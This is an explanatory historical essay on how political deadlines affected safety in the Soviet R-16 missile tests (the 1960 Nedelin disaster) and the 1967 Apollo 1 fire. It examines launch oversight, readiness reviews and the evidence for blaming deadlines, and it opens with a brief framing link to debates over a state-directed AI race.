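# Political deadlines and safety in state rocket programmes, and what they suggest about a state-directed AI race

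## How political dates entered missile and space programmes

A political deadline is a date set for reasons outside the engineering, such as an anniversary, a promise to a legislature or the possibility that a rival might get there first. Soviet and American leaders attached such dates to rockets from 1957 onwards. Several of the heaviest losses in the two countries' programmes came in projects working to a political deadline, including the explosion of the R-16 missile in 1960, the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, the four failures of the N1 Moon rocket between 1969 and 1972 and the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Historians and investigators still disagree about how much the deadlines contributed to these losses, compared with design, money, secrecy and organisation. The question has drawn new interest since politicians and researchers began to argue over whether governments should direct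 the development of the most capable artificial intelligence, and how fast.

### Prestige and deterrence

Sergei Korolev's design bureau near Moscow built the R-7, the rocket that started the competition, to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 21 August 1957 it flew 6,500 kilometres to its target area in Kamchatka. The Soviet government announced the success, but the American public took little notice, according to *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme (Siddiqi, 2000). Six weeks later an R-7 put the 84-kilogram Sputnik into orbit, and the reaction was much stronger. Sputnik persuaded people abroad that the Soviet Union was a power to reckon with, which decades of speeches about socialism had failed to do. In a preface to *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011), the memoirs of Korolev's deputy Boris Chertok, Siddiqi writes that politicians on both sides came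 to equate victory in space with pre-eminence on Earth. The United States founded NASA in response to the early Soviet successes, and after Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 President Kennedy gave the agency the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

The R-7 was a poor weapon. Crews needed eight to ten hours to fuel it with kerosene and supercold liquid oxygen, and they had to empty it again if the launch did not go ahead. The Ministry of Defence had proposed about fifty launch pads, but they cost so much that the state built only four, one of them for space launches. Deterring an attack requires missiles that can launch quickly, so Soviet leaders turned to propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. Many of these are toxic, corrosive and hypergolic, meaning that the fuel and oxidiser ignite on contact. The R-16 was to be the intercontinental missile that used them.

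Prestige and deterrence are both motives for a crash programme, a state project given top priority and unusual resources to produce a technology as fast as possible. Historians usually treat such projects as a branch of "big science", which Siddiqi (2014) summarises in *Fighting Each Other* as typically involving money, manpower, enormous machines and often the military. A crash programme differs from a political deadline, and either can occur without the other. For example, the scientific satellite that became Sputnik 3 officially ranked far below Korolev's missile work, but by one account its launch had to suit an election in Italy. Schedule pressure is a third thing, the sense that delay will have bad consequences, and engineers can feel it even when nobody has told them to hurry.

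### Who could order, delay or stop a launch

Soviet rocket builders worked in design bureaus, each led by a chief designer responsible for a whole rocket or a main system such as the engines or guidance. The ministry that made artillery had overseen this work since 1946, according to the website RussianSpaceWeb. Its successor, the State Committee for Defence Technology, took over in 1958, and the Ministry of General Machine Building in 1965. From December 1957 a Military-Industrial Commission supervised the whole defence industry. On paper, Korolev reported to the head of the State Committee, who reported up through the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and then a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee to Nikita Khrushchev. Siddiqi regards this chain as a formality that rarely worked as intended. Khrushchev consulted Korolev directly, and for some years Korolev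 could telephone him.

A State Commission decided whether to launch. The government set up each commission for the tests of one rocket and dissolved it afterwards. The R-7's commission had fourteen members: a chairman from the top of the defence industry, Korolev as his deputy, five other chief designers, three officers and four more officials. All of them came from organisations that were making the missile, buying it or supervising the work, and none represented an independent inspectorate.

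The State Commission could still act as a check on Korolev, but it could also give way to political pressure. In June 1957, a valve that his bureau had fitted wrongly stopped a launch. Korolev tried to hide the error behind technical language, but the chairman, Vasily Ryabikov, realised what he was doing. That autumn, several members did not want to use an R-7 to launch a satellite. Korolev proposed letting the Party's ruling Presidium decide whether the country wished to be first in space, and the members dropped their objections because none of them wanted the blame for a wrong guess.

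The Soviet armed forces ordered the rockets, paid for them and launched them. In December 1959 Khrushchev created a separate service, the Strategic Missile Forces, to control all ballistic missiles, and troops from that service or its offshoots launched every Soviet spacecraft until 1991. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, when money was short the service favoured weapons over space missions it considered useless spectacles.

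The same article contrasts this tangle of rival bureaus with NASA, a centralised agency of the federal government. NASA too divided the work, between a headquarters in Washington, field centres such as Johnson in Texas, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida, and the private contractors who built the hardware. What held them together before a launch was the flight readiness review, a series of meetings at which contractors and managers certify that a vehicle may fly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, described how it worked for the shuttle:

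- At Level IV the contractors certified in writing that the parts they answered for were ready.
- At Level III project managers at the centres reviewed those certificates.
- At Level II the programme manager at Johnson took endorsements from every part of the shuttle programme.
- At Level I the head of space flight at headquarters chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch.

A Mission Management Team then took charge 48 hours before launch and met a day before it to deal with unfinished work, new problems and the weather. A chart from the commission's hearings lists seven boards, in ascending order, for the booster rockets alone.

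In principle a NASA contractor could hold up a launch by withholding a signature, but senior managers knew only what the level below had reported to them. In the case of Challenger, the contractor's objections never reached the senior NASA managers at Levels I and II. A Soviet chief designer might sit in the same room as the minister and the marshal, but he was in a weak position to object because he depended on both for his next project.

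NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, allow a vehicle to pass a readiness review with open items and waivers, provided managers have examined them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A waiver is a recorded decision to fly although the vehicle does not meet some requirement or launch constraint. Because the process leaves room for judgement by design, a deadline can influence that judgement without anyone breaking a rule.

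The other safeguard is a physical test called a static firing, in which engineers run a stage's engines while a stand holds it down. They can then see how engines, pumps and pipes behave together without losing a rocket. The R-7 first flew only after its complete stages had passed static tests. Ground firings in 1956 also showed Korolev that the engines were producing less thrust from each kilogram of propellant than he had planned. That was too little for the heavy satellite he meant to launch first, so he switched to a simple one. Such tests need large stands, money and months, and the N1 flew without a test of its complete first stage.

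### Four kinds of date

The simplest kind of political date is an anniversary. Korolev and his colleagues hoped to launch the first satellite on 17 September 1957, the centenary of the Russian space theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, but they missed the date. The next anniversary mattered more. Days after Sputnik's launch, Khrushchev asked whether Korolev could launch something else for the fortieth anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November. Korolev proposed sending up a dog. The formal order came on 12 October, and a senior Party official told the designers to meet the date "without fail". Sputnik 2 launched on 3 November with the dog Laika on board.

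Programmes also set dates to get ahead of a rival's expected move, and these dates are only as sound as the information behind them. The State Commission had chosen 6 October for Sputnik based on the progress of the work. Korolev then learned that American delegates would present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington that day, and concluded that it would accompany a launch. Local KGB officers assured him that it would not, but he insisted, and the commission brought the launch forward by two days. There was no American launch. The earlier date was political even though the chief engineer had pressed for it, because whether a date is political depends on the reason for it and not on who gives the order.

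A third group of deadlines comes from promises to funders, such as a number of flights a year or a milestone before the next budget. Missing one damages a programme's credibility and funding more than its prestige. The shuttle programme had to work to a promised flight rate. Soviet organisations had no legislature to fear, but their superiors kept track of delays. In August 1965, according to the second part of Siddiqi's history for NASA, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission called a meeting on the state of space research and singled out one bureau for being far behind with its lunar spacecraft.

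Physics determines launch windows. Earth and Mars come into position for an economical flight about every 26 months. Political dates come from anniversaries, rivals' moves and promises, though the decision that a spacecraft must make a particular window rather than wait for the next may well be political too. Physical and political considerations can also affect the same launch time. The commission timed the first R-7 launch so that cameras could follow the ascent in daylight and observers could see the dummy warhead come down against a dark sky. It also wanted to hide the flight from American tracking stations.

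Setting a political date is not necessarily foolish, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may have a good reason to hurry. The question here is how hurrying affects the work.

### How a date can reduce safety

A political date can do harm only by changing what people do before the launch. It can do this in four ways, each easier to see in an invented example from outside rocketry.

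A programme may drop a test to meet a political date. Suppose a town has invited the king to open its new bridge on Saturday, and the builders skip the week of load trials to be ready in time. The bridge may be sound, but if it isn't, the builders have lost the chance to find out before people use it.

To meet a deadline, people may do jobs at the same time that should be done in order. If a hospital is due to open on Monday, for example, electricians might connect the live supply while plumbers are still filling the pipes above them. Each job is routine by itself, but doing them together is dangerous, and it also puts more people near the hazard than either job requires.

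Managers may ask objectors to prove danger instead of asking others to prove safety. For example, if a mechanic doubts a worn tyre while passengers are waiting, the airline may ask him to show that it will burst rather than ask anyone to show that it will hold. That is hard for the objector, who is often worried because there are no data for the conditions ahead. Witnesses told the Rogers Commission that NASA's reviews normally put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly.

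The people who would object may also be absent when the decision is made. For example, a mayor who wants a tunnel open by the election might schedule the meeting for an evening when the fire chief is away. Nobody then has to overrule the fire chief, and the minutes record no dissent.

Test plans and shift logs record dropped tests and overlapping work. A reversed burden of proof can be traced only if someone wrote down or remembers what people said, and the absence of someone who would have objected is even harder to find in the files. All four problems can also occur without a deadline. A programme may drop a test because it cannot afford the test stand, and secrecy keeps experts out of meetings even when there is no rush.

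### Three questions for each case

A disaster that follows a deadline does not show that the deadline caused it. Almost every launch had a date of some kind, including the successful ones. Sputnik flew two days early for a bad reason and worked. Before that launch, Korolev had told his engineers that nobody would hurry them and that he would stop for the smallest doubt. New rockets also failed for reasons other than deadlines. The first R-7 was lost in May 1957 to a fire that began with a fuel leak, and another broke up in April 1958 because of vibration at its resonant frequencies. A bad design can cause both a delay and an accident, which makes the deadline look like the cause. People who testify after a disaster may also prefer to blame the schedule rather than their own work.

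Even when a project was clearly rushed, it can be hard to tell what effect the rush had. Korolev's team built Sputnik 2 in under a month and, to save work, left it attached to the rocket's core. The cabin overheated and Laika died within hours of the launch, as the Russian scientist Dimitri Malashenkov disclosed in 2002. Siddiqi attributes the overheating to faults in the thermal control system, and notes that other accounts blame the attached core. Either problem could have resulted from the rush, or from inexperience, since nobody had ever kept an animal alive in orbit.

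A claim that a deadline caused a loss therefore needs evidence of who demanded the deadline, what specific objection reached a decision-maker beforehand, and whether the objection was overruled because of the deadline. The third is the easiest to omit from accounts of famous accidents, because a warning and a deadline together seem enough to explain what happened.

Sputnik 3 is a small example in which nobody was hurt. Khrushchev reportedly wanted the satellite launched in time to help the Italian Communist Party in an election. There was reportedly some doubt beforehand about whether its data recorder worked, and Korolev may have chosen to launch without checking it. The satellite reached orbit on 15 May 1958, but the recorder failed, and the gaps in the data kept Soviet scientists from proving that a continuous belt of radiation surrounds the Earth. The case provides a name for the first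 question and a plausible objection for the second, but not who raised it. The only evidence on the third is a story that Siddiqi himself presents as rumour, citing the memoir of the physicist Roald Sagdeev. Much of the Soviet evidence is of this kind, because leaders and designers settled things by telephone and censors suppressed failures until the late 1980s. Chertok, whose memoirs are among the fullest, warns readers that they are not strict historical research.

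## The R-16 explosion at Baikonur, October 1960

The first R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at the Tyuratam test range (now Baikonur) in Kazakhstan on 24 October 1960, two weeks before the anniversary of the Revolution. The fire killed at least 78 people, among them Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Missile Forces and chaired the State Commission for the missile's tests. The accident is usually named after him, and several writers blame it on his haste.

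The explosion is unusually well documented for a Soviet failure. In the 1990s the Russian government released papers from October 1960, including the telegram reporting the accident to Moscow, a list of casualties and the investigators' findings. These papers cover the technical cause and the results, but historians depend on survivors' accounts and second-hand memoirs for what people said to each other at the pad. Most of the survivors gave their accounts about thirty years later.

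### A storable missile and an earlier date

Mikhail Yangel, a chief designer and Korolev's rival, offered the R-16 as a replacement for the slow-fuelling R-7. The two-stage missile stood more than 30 metres tall and weighed 141 tonnes at launch. It burned unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine, with nitric acid as the oxidiser. In principle, a crew could fill an R-16 and leave it standing until someone ordered a launch.

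The two liquids are hypergolic, meaning they ignite on contact, so the engine needs no igniter. It starts whenever valves let the fuel and oxidiser meet, even if a valve opens by mistake. Rocket workers nicknamed the mixture "devil's venom". According to Gizmodo's *How Not to Launch a Rocket*, the liquids also seeped from dozens of pipe joints and tank seams.

Soviet leaders badly wanted the R-16. The United States was deploying its Atlas missiles, and shortly before the planned launch Khrushchev boasted in a speech at the United Nations that Soviet factories were turning out strategic rockets like sausages. As Siddiqi points out, this was untrue of intercontinental missiles, and the R-16 was supposed to make it true.

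According to Boris Chertok's memoirs, as summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), the first R-16 was due to fly in July 1961, and work was ahead of schedule. Nedelin then decided to launch by 7 November 1960, about eight months earlier. Other writers say Yangel shared in the decision but disagree about how willing he was. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* says that both men hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for the 7 November holiday, and that Yangel was impatient to show what his bureau could do. Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* says he agreed only reluctantly, under Nedelin's prodding, to send the missile to the range.

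In either version, he sent the missile in September with many technical problems unsolved. Tests at Tyuratam began on 26 September, and veterans of the range later agreed that it had given trouble from the first day. Much of the trouble was in the flight control system, a new design from Boris Konoplev's bureau in Kharkov. The State Commission met on 3 October, approved the list of launch personnel and set the launch for 23 October, fifteen days before the anniversary.

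### The missile that nobody could empty

At eight in the morning on 21 October a crew moved the missile out of its assembly building, and an hour later it was standing on the left-hand pad at Site 41. The first checks went well. On 23 October the crew filled the tanks.

The safety rules required everyone without a task to leave before fuelling. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Nedelin and Yangel ignored this rule and stayed, as did about 150 other people. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, and Lieutenant Colonel Grigoryants, whose directorate was testing the R-16, should have sent them away but did not. Both were Nedelin's subordinates, and Gerchik was also one of his deputies on the State Commission.

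At about this time the crew found a propellant leak of 142 to 145 drops a minute. The technical managers decided the leak was acceptable if contained, and they assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it.

Once the missile was fuelled, there was also no safe way to stop. Nobody had written a procedure for draining an R-16, and the propellants were so corrosive that this missile could not have flown after draining. The programme therefore had to either launch it or write it off.

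Thin membranes in the R-16's pipes kept the propellants from reaching the engines until small explosive charges burst them shortly before launch. The electrical faults began on 23 October, when technicians sent the command to burst the membranes on the second stage's oxidiser line. The control panel, which was flawed in both design and manufacture, burst the membranes on the first stage's fuel line instead. A missile in that condition could stand fuelled for no more than two days. A few minutes later the charges on the valves of one first-stage engine went off without a command. A device that distributed current around the missile also failed.

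The two-day limit, which came from a faulty panel and corrosive chemicals, was now the tightest deadline on the pad. This matters when judging the anniversary's influence, because from that afternoon the launch team had a reason to hurry that would have existed at any time of year.

Gerchik later said that his team proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but was refused. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. Siddiqi writes that the State Commission ordered the crew to make all repairs with the tanks full. At about six in the evening, the launch team stopped its launch preparations so it could replace the valves and the current distributor, and the managers postponed the launch to the next day.

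### Monday, 24 October

In the morning the managers decided to continue. By then nobody trusted the control panel to burst the remaining membranes, so engineers connected separate electrical supplies to do it. Konoplev followed the checks on his control system from a bus parked on the launch pad.

As the launch time approached, the members of the State Commission gathered at an observation post 800 metres away, where workers had built a wooden terrace for them. After hearing of another thirty-minute delay, Nedelin asked for a car to take him to the pad to find out what was happening, and many of his subordinates followed. Eyewitnesses recalled that the Kremlin phoned him at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. They thought the caller might have been Khrushchev.

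Gerchik had a chair brought to the pad for Nedelin and a couch for the other officials. Nedelin sat 15 to 20 metres from the leaking missile. When someone suggested that he leave, he reportedly asked what there was to be afraid of and whether he wasn't an officer. Close colleagues later described his presence as devotion to the job, while other veterans said it distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

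By evening, between 200 and 250 people were near the missile, including some who had no connection with it. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, who ran the tests of Korolev's R-7, had come because he needed Nedelin's signature on the papers for a new R-7 pad. Yet by one account, guards turned away an engineer carrying the only available draft diagram of the missile's electrical system because he did not have permission to enter. The technicians were running out of time and doing several tests and launch preparations at once.

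Yangel was away from the missile when it exploded. General Aleksandr Mrykin had invited him and Andronik Iosifyan, a leading electrical engineer, to go for a cigarette. Iosifyan brought a colleague named Bogomolov. According to Chertok's memoirs, the two engineers hoped to use the break to persuade Yangel to postpone the launch again.

### How resetting a switch started the engine

The R-16 carried a sequencer, a device that moved through a series of positions and switched on the missile's systems in the order needed for flight. After the day's tests, someone had left it in its post-launch position. The crew in the command bunker noticed and decided to return it to zero.

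Resetting the sequencer would normally have been harmless, because three things stood between it and a running engine. Two of them had already gone.

1. The onboard batteries of both stages were live. One source explains that the crew had switched them on early because they were worried about how the batteries would work in the cold.
2. The crew had already burst the second stage's membranes, so a single valve was holding the propellants back from the engine.
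3. On its way to zero the sequencer passed through the position that opened this valve. Yangel's engineers had meant the command as a backup, in case the main system failed to start the second stage in flight.

Siddiqi notes that Konoplev's control system had no circuit to block a stray command of this kind. In his memoirs, Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei repeats the account of a witness in the bunker who heard one person ask whether to move the sequencer to zero and another tell him to go ahead. The exchange is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the people involved thought they were only resetting equipment after a test.

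The second-stage engine fired at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch. Its flame, pointing straight down at the full first stage, broke through the bottom of that stage's oxidiser tank and then destroyed the second stage's fuel tank, according to *День, когда не стартуют ракеты* (2021), an anniversary notice from the Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations. The fireball reached 120 metres across. People working high on the service platforms had no way down. Those on the ground ran into the perimeter fence or got stuck in newly laid tar as it melted. Some jumped into pits around the pad and suffocated in the fumes.

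Two popular accounts give a different cause. A 1989 article in the Soviet magazine Ogonyok, summarised by Oberg (1990) in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, suggested that a technician had probably plugged the first stage's cable into the second stage's socket. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*, a web page accompanying the American television series, also blames a bad wiring connection. The sequencer explanation has better support because it comes from the official investigators, who could examine the wreck and perhaps the controls too. During the fire, General Matrenin, who was in the bunker, had shouted at his men not to touch the main panel, to preserve the switch positions.

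### Counting the dead

Four figures for the death toll are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Deaths | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | The names on the memorial in the rocket workers' town, which leave out Nedelin and others buried elsewhere | The memorial, and a Soviet government statement of 1989 |
| 78 | 74 people killed at the site and 4 who died in hospital | A Russian state commission's report of 1994 |
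| 92 | The same 74, with 16 who died later of their injuries and 2 soldiers found outside the site | The range's list of October 1960 with later additions, as given by RussianSpaceWeb |
| 126 | All deaths, with no breakdown | Chertok's memoirs, followed by Siddiqi |

The totals of 78 and 92 both start from a list of 74 dead, which the acting commander of the range signed on 27 and 28 October. The list also names 49 injured people, and the totals differ mostly in how many of them they include as later deaths. The Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations' anniversary notice, *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024), gives 78 as the official number and also mentions Chertok's figure of 126.

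The death toll of 92 has the clearest derivation, but it may be too low. RussianSpaceWeb breaks it down into 74 military and 18 civilian dead, but also reports that the army buried 84 soldiers and officers in a mass grave, and the two military figures cannot both be right. On the fiftieth anniversary, the Russian space agency Roscosmos gave a figure of 126 but warned that the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 150. Siddiqi found totals from 92 to 165 in the Russian literature.

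At least four of the State Commission's eighteen members died: Nedelin, Konoplev, Lev Grishin of the State Committee for Defence Technology, and one of Yangel's deputies. Grishin died eleven days after the explosion. Gerchik survived with severe burns.

### The Brezhnev commission

Yangel sent a telegram to the Kremlin that night, reporting a fire during final preparations, as many as a hundred casualties including several dozen dead, and an ongoing search for Nedelin. Khrushchev told Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to fly to the range with a group of experts. They reached the pad by nine the next morning. Brezhnev told the staff that the commission did not intend to punish anyone, and reportedly added that the guilty had already been punished.

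The commission traced the fire to flaws in the control system, which allowed the valve to open before launch and which earlier tests had not revealed. It added that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the sequencer before switching on the onboard power. It also criticised the test's managers for being too confident that a complex missile would behave safely and for making decisions without thorough analysis.

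The findings that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not mention the anniversary or any pressure from above. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the investigators were not independent of the people who might have applied it. Konstantin Rudnev ran the State Committee responsible for building the missile, and Dmitry Ustinov chaired the Military-Industrial Commission above it. Siddiqi also mentions an accident commission headed by Yangel. None of these men had much reason to record that the date was a mistake, since that would have raised the question of who had approved it.

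They recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. They also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days, a second pad finished and test launches resumed in November. The programme missed the November target, and an R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961. Later accounts call that flight a success, though Oberg wrote in 1990 that the 1961 tests failed, probably because so many experienced engineers had died.

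Even so, the missile flew five months before the July date in Chertok's account. If he remembered the date correctly, the original plan had a good deal of slack, and bringing the flight forward was not absurd in itself. But in October the programme did not have enough time to deal with the faults that had already appeared.

The accident also delayed Vostok, the spacecraft that was to carry the first person into orbit. Nedelin had chaired the State Commission for Vostok, and several of the organisations building the spacecraft also worked on the R-16. Active work on it stopped for more than two weeks, and a piloted flight planned for December 1960 slipped to 1961.

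### Secrecy

On 26 October Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and mentioned no other deaths. Officials advised the families to say that their relatives had also died in a plane crash. Officials at first refused to tell the survivors' doctors which chemical had poisoned their patients, and gave way only after several demands. The range built a memorial at the mass grave three years later.

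An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion that December, but Western analysts could not establish what had exploded. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, described it as a nuclear-powered missile. The émigré scientist Zhores Medvedev thought it was a Moon rocket.

Oberg, an American writer on the Soviet space programme, published a third theory in 1981. He knew that two Mars probes had failed to reach space earlier in October, and he supposed that the explosion had destroyed another. He thought Nedelin was under intense pressure to launch because the planets were moving out of position and Khrushchev wanted a triumph to go with his visit to the United Nations. The Ogonyok article of 1989 then identified the rocket as a military missile, to which planetary positions did not matter. Oberg had been right about Nedelin, the repairs on a fuelled rocket and the second-stage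 engine, but his deadline, though convincing, was for a Mars launch. His mistake shows how easily a writer who knows that there was a rush can find a date to explain it.

Survivors could not speak freely about the accident until 1990, and the main documents appeared in 1994.

### How much of it was Nedelin's fault

Smithsonian magazine calls Nedelin the man who caused the disaster. Oberg wrote that Nedelin broke every standard of safety when he ordered technicians onto the pad. The strongest charge against him is that he increased the number of deaths. He outranked the officers who should have cleared the area, and while he sat beside the missile they could hardly order anyone else to leave. People with no work there followed him in. If he had stayed at the observation post and insisted that others do the same, the fire would have killed far fewer people, though the technicians on the platforms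 would still have been in danger.

He explains the fire itself less well. The engine fired because of a fault in the control system and the order in which the crew did two routine jobs. Konoplev's bureau had designed that system, and the fault would still have been there in July 1961 unless someone had found it first. More months of testing might well have exposed it. But the commission wrote only that earlier tests had missed the fault, and did not report that anyone had cancelled a test to save time.

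Yangel bears a good part of the responsibility. He was the technical manager of the tests as well as the designer, he released a missile with known faults, and he stayed on the pad during fuelling. He was also competing with Korolev for the next generation of missiles. When Khrushchev asked him why he was still alive, Yangel reportedly replied that he had gone for a smoke and that it was all his fault, which is better evidence of his state of mind than of what caused the accident. He later had a heart attack and missed months of work.

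Because there was no draining procedure, anyone who wanted to empty the missile on 23 October would have had to improvise a way to remove many tonnes of toxic, corrosive liquid from a leaking vehicle with unreliable electrics. This weakens the usual account, including NOVA's, that Nedelin simply refused the safe choice. Draining the missile might still have been the right decision, especially if they had first sent everyone else away. But the people who brought a hypergolic missile to the pad made that decision much harder by not planning for a cancelled launch.

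Missile designers also expected to lose missiles in early tests. In a September 1960 paper on Vostok, Korolev and his fellow designers wrote that the industry's usual practices would not do for a spacecraft with a person on board, because failure was unacceptable. By the ordinary standards of missile testing, it was reasonable to risk losing a doubtful R-16, but the mistake was to do so with a couple of hundred people standing around it.

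Chertok apparently also found the engineering explanation too narrow. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a post on a rocketry forum, quotes him as writing that what happened could not be explained in terms of reliability engineering.

### What the anniversary explains

According to Chertok, Nedelin demanded the November date and Yangel at least went along with it. Khrushchev certainly wanted the missile, but Siddiqi and RussianSpaceWeb describe no document in which he ordered a launch by 7 November. Accounts of calls from the Kremlin rely on eyewitnesses' memories, and nobody is sure who was calling.

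The important objection was the proposal to drain the tanks. The main witness to it is Gerchik, who had an interest in showing that his own men had wanted to stop. The proposal was about the general danger of working on a fuelled missile, and nobody is known to have warned about the sequencer. Iosifyan and Bogomolov had another objection ready, but the missile exploded before it could have any effect.

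There is little evidence that the proposal to drain the missile was rejected because of the anniversary. Nedelin's reported answer was about nuclear war and did not mention the holiday. The two-day limit gave him a separate reason to press on, since he would have lost the missile by waiting. The best argument that the anniversary mattered is the time a replacement would have needed. The checks in the assembly building had taken from 26 September to 20 October. A second missile that started the same checks on 24 October and took as long would have reached the pad in mid-November, too late for the anniversary. Draining the first R-16 therefore probably meant missing the deadline, and Nedelin must have known it.

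The political deadline helps explain why a missile with so many unresolved faults was on the pad in October, and why the crew were testing it and preparing for launch at the same time. Once the tanks were full, the deadline's influence is much harder to separate from that of the military demand for the weapon. Brezhnev's commission wanted to launch again in November, even though dozens of people had just been buried and a launch by the holiday was almost certainly impossible.

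## The Apollo 1 fire, January 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy in Florida. They were in a sealed Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. NASA had planned to launch them into Earth orbit on 21 February, on a mission it called AS-204 and later renamed Apollo 1. Within months the New York Times and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee blamed the deaths on President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing.

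The evidence is much better than for the R-16. Instruments recorded the spacecraft's last minute, a review board published nearly 3,000 pages in under ten weeks, and committees of both houses of Congress questioned the managers.

### From Kennedy's promise to a delivery schedule

On 28 April 1961, sixteen days after Gagarin's flight, Vice President Lyndon Johnson sent Kennedy a memorandum on how to respond. The Black Vault's copy of *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of NASA documents, includes the memorandum. Johnson identified a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the decade was out, which gave the engineers two or three years more than Johnson had suggested. The date was political both because it began with a guess about the Soviet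 Union and because it became a promise to Congress, which paid for the work.

George Mueller, who took charge of manned space flight at NASA in the autumn of 1963, restructured the programme and turned the promise into a schedule that he thought the engineers could meet. He also had a financial reason to keep to it. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo cost more than $2.5 billion in 1965, and the spacecraft alone cost about $1 billion a year. When people asked why NASA was in such a hurry, Mueller replied that going more slowly meant paying everyone for longer.

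North American Aviation built the command module, which carried the astronauts, and the attached service module, which held the main engine and supplies. It also built the second stage of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. By 1965 it was behind schedule on all three, and NASA had to keep changing its plans. Mueller moved the first crewed flight back to a later rocket, AS-204, and cut seven spacecraft from the programme to save money and time. The flight, due in October 1966, then slipped to February 1967. NASA's January 1967 schedule still allowed for a Moon landing before the end of 1968, a year ahead of Kennedy's deadline.

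### The Phillips review

Mueller asked Major General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, to find out why North American was behind schedule and over budget. Phillips took a team through the company's plants between 22 November and 6 December 1965. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company's president, Leland Atwood, that he could find no real basis for confidence in North American's future performance.

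The spacecraft meant for the first crewed flight and an important ground-test spacecraft were both more than a year behind schedule. Each department at North American drew up its own schedule and budget, and when work fell behind, managers changed the plan to match. NASA's inspectors kept finding faults that the company's inspectors had missed. The factory was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do. Phillips also worried that delays and compromises in the ground tests would leave NASA without fully qualified vehicles for the Moon landing.

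Phillips wanted North American to finish hardware before it left the factory, tighten its inspections, keep a current list of unresolved problems and give its programme managers real control. He thought the company could do the job better with fewer people. Atwood was to reply by the end of January 1966. Mueller added a letter saying he had "absolutely no confidence" in the company's future commitments. Neither Phillips nor Mueller offered the company more time. When Phillips went back in April 1966, he told Atwood the company was moving in the right direction.

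His summary findings do not mention cabin fires, oxygen or the hatch. They became a scandal mainly because NASA had not told Congress about them. At a hearing on 27 February 1967, Senator Walter Mondale, who had heard about the report from a television reporter, asked NASA's administrator, James Webb, about it. Webb said he knew of no such report. His subordinates had never shown it to him. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a committee memo on the affair, says the report had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress informed as the law required.

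The Senate committee accepted NASA's testimony that Phillips's findings had nothing to do with the accident. The findings were unrelated to the fire hazard, but they did bear on the condition of the spacecraft. Phillips had told North American in December 1965 that unfinished hardware was unacceptable, and eight months later NASA let the company ship Grissom's spacecraft with more than a hundred significant pieces of work undone.

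### Oxygen, nylon and an inward-opening hatch

On the day of the fire, the cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch. Air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch, of which oxygen accounts for only about 3, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air. Materials that hardly burn in air can burn fiercely in pure oxygen at that pressure.

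The cabin contained a lot of flammable material. Technicians had hung nylon nets to keep dropped objects out of the equipment and stuck about three square metres of Velcro to the walls for the crew to attach things to. The coolant, a mixture of glycol and water, was also a hazard because when it leaked and dried, it left a residue that could burn and conduct electricity.

Wires ran through every part of the cabin. Their Teflon insulation resisted fire well, but it wore through easily when rubbed and slowly gave way where something pressed on it. A bare live wire that touches metal produces an arc. In tests with oxygen at nearly the same pressure as in the cabin, sparks from an arc ignited material several inches away, and no circuit breaker could act fast enough to prevent the arc.

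The hatch had three layers, and the innermost opened into the cabin. Cabin pressure held it against its frame, which helped keep it sealed in space. At the start of the test, the cabin was 2 pounds per square inch above the outside air, enough to press on the hatch with about 1.4 tonnes per square metre. By the time the cabin burst, the load had risen to about 10 tonnes per square metre. The crew could not have moved the hatch without first letting the gas out, and the vent valve was far too small to release it fast enough in a fire. Even at normal pressure, opening all three layers took at least 90 seconds.

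Some of these choices were meant to make the spacecraft safer. North American had suggested an outward-opening hatch with explosive bolts, but NASA refused because one had blown open by accident after Grissom's 1961 spaceflight, and the capsule had sunk.

North American had also proposed mixing nitrogen with the oxygen, and NASA overruled that too. In space, astronauts can breathe pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch, which allows a lighter cabin. A mixture requires extra equipment to keep the proportions right, and a fault can leave the crew short of oxygen. In 1960 a test pilot passed out and was badly hurt when nitrogen-rich air leaked into his suit during a Mercury test. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, reviewed the question with his specialists in March 1965. They decided that pure oxygen was safer, simpler and lighter, and that they would prevent fires by keeping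 flammable materials out.

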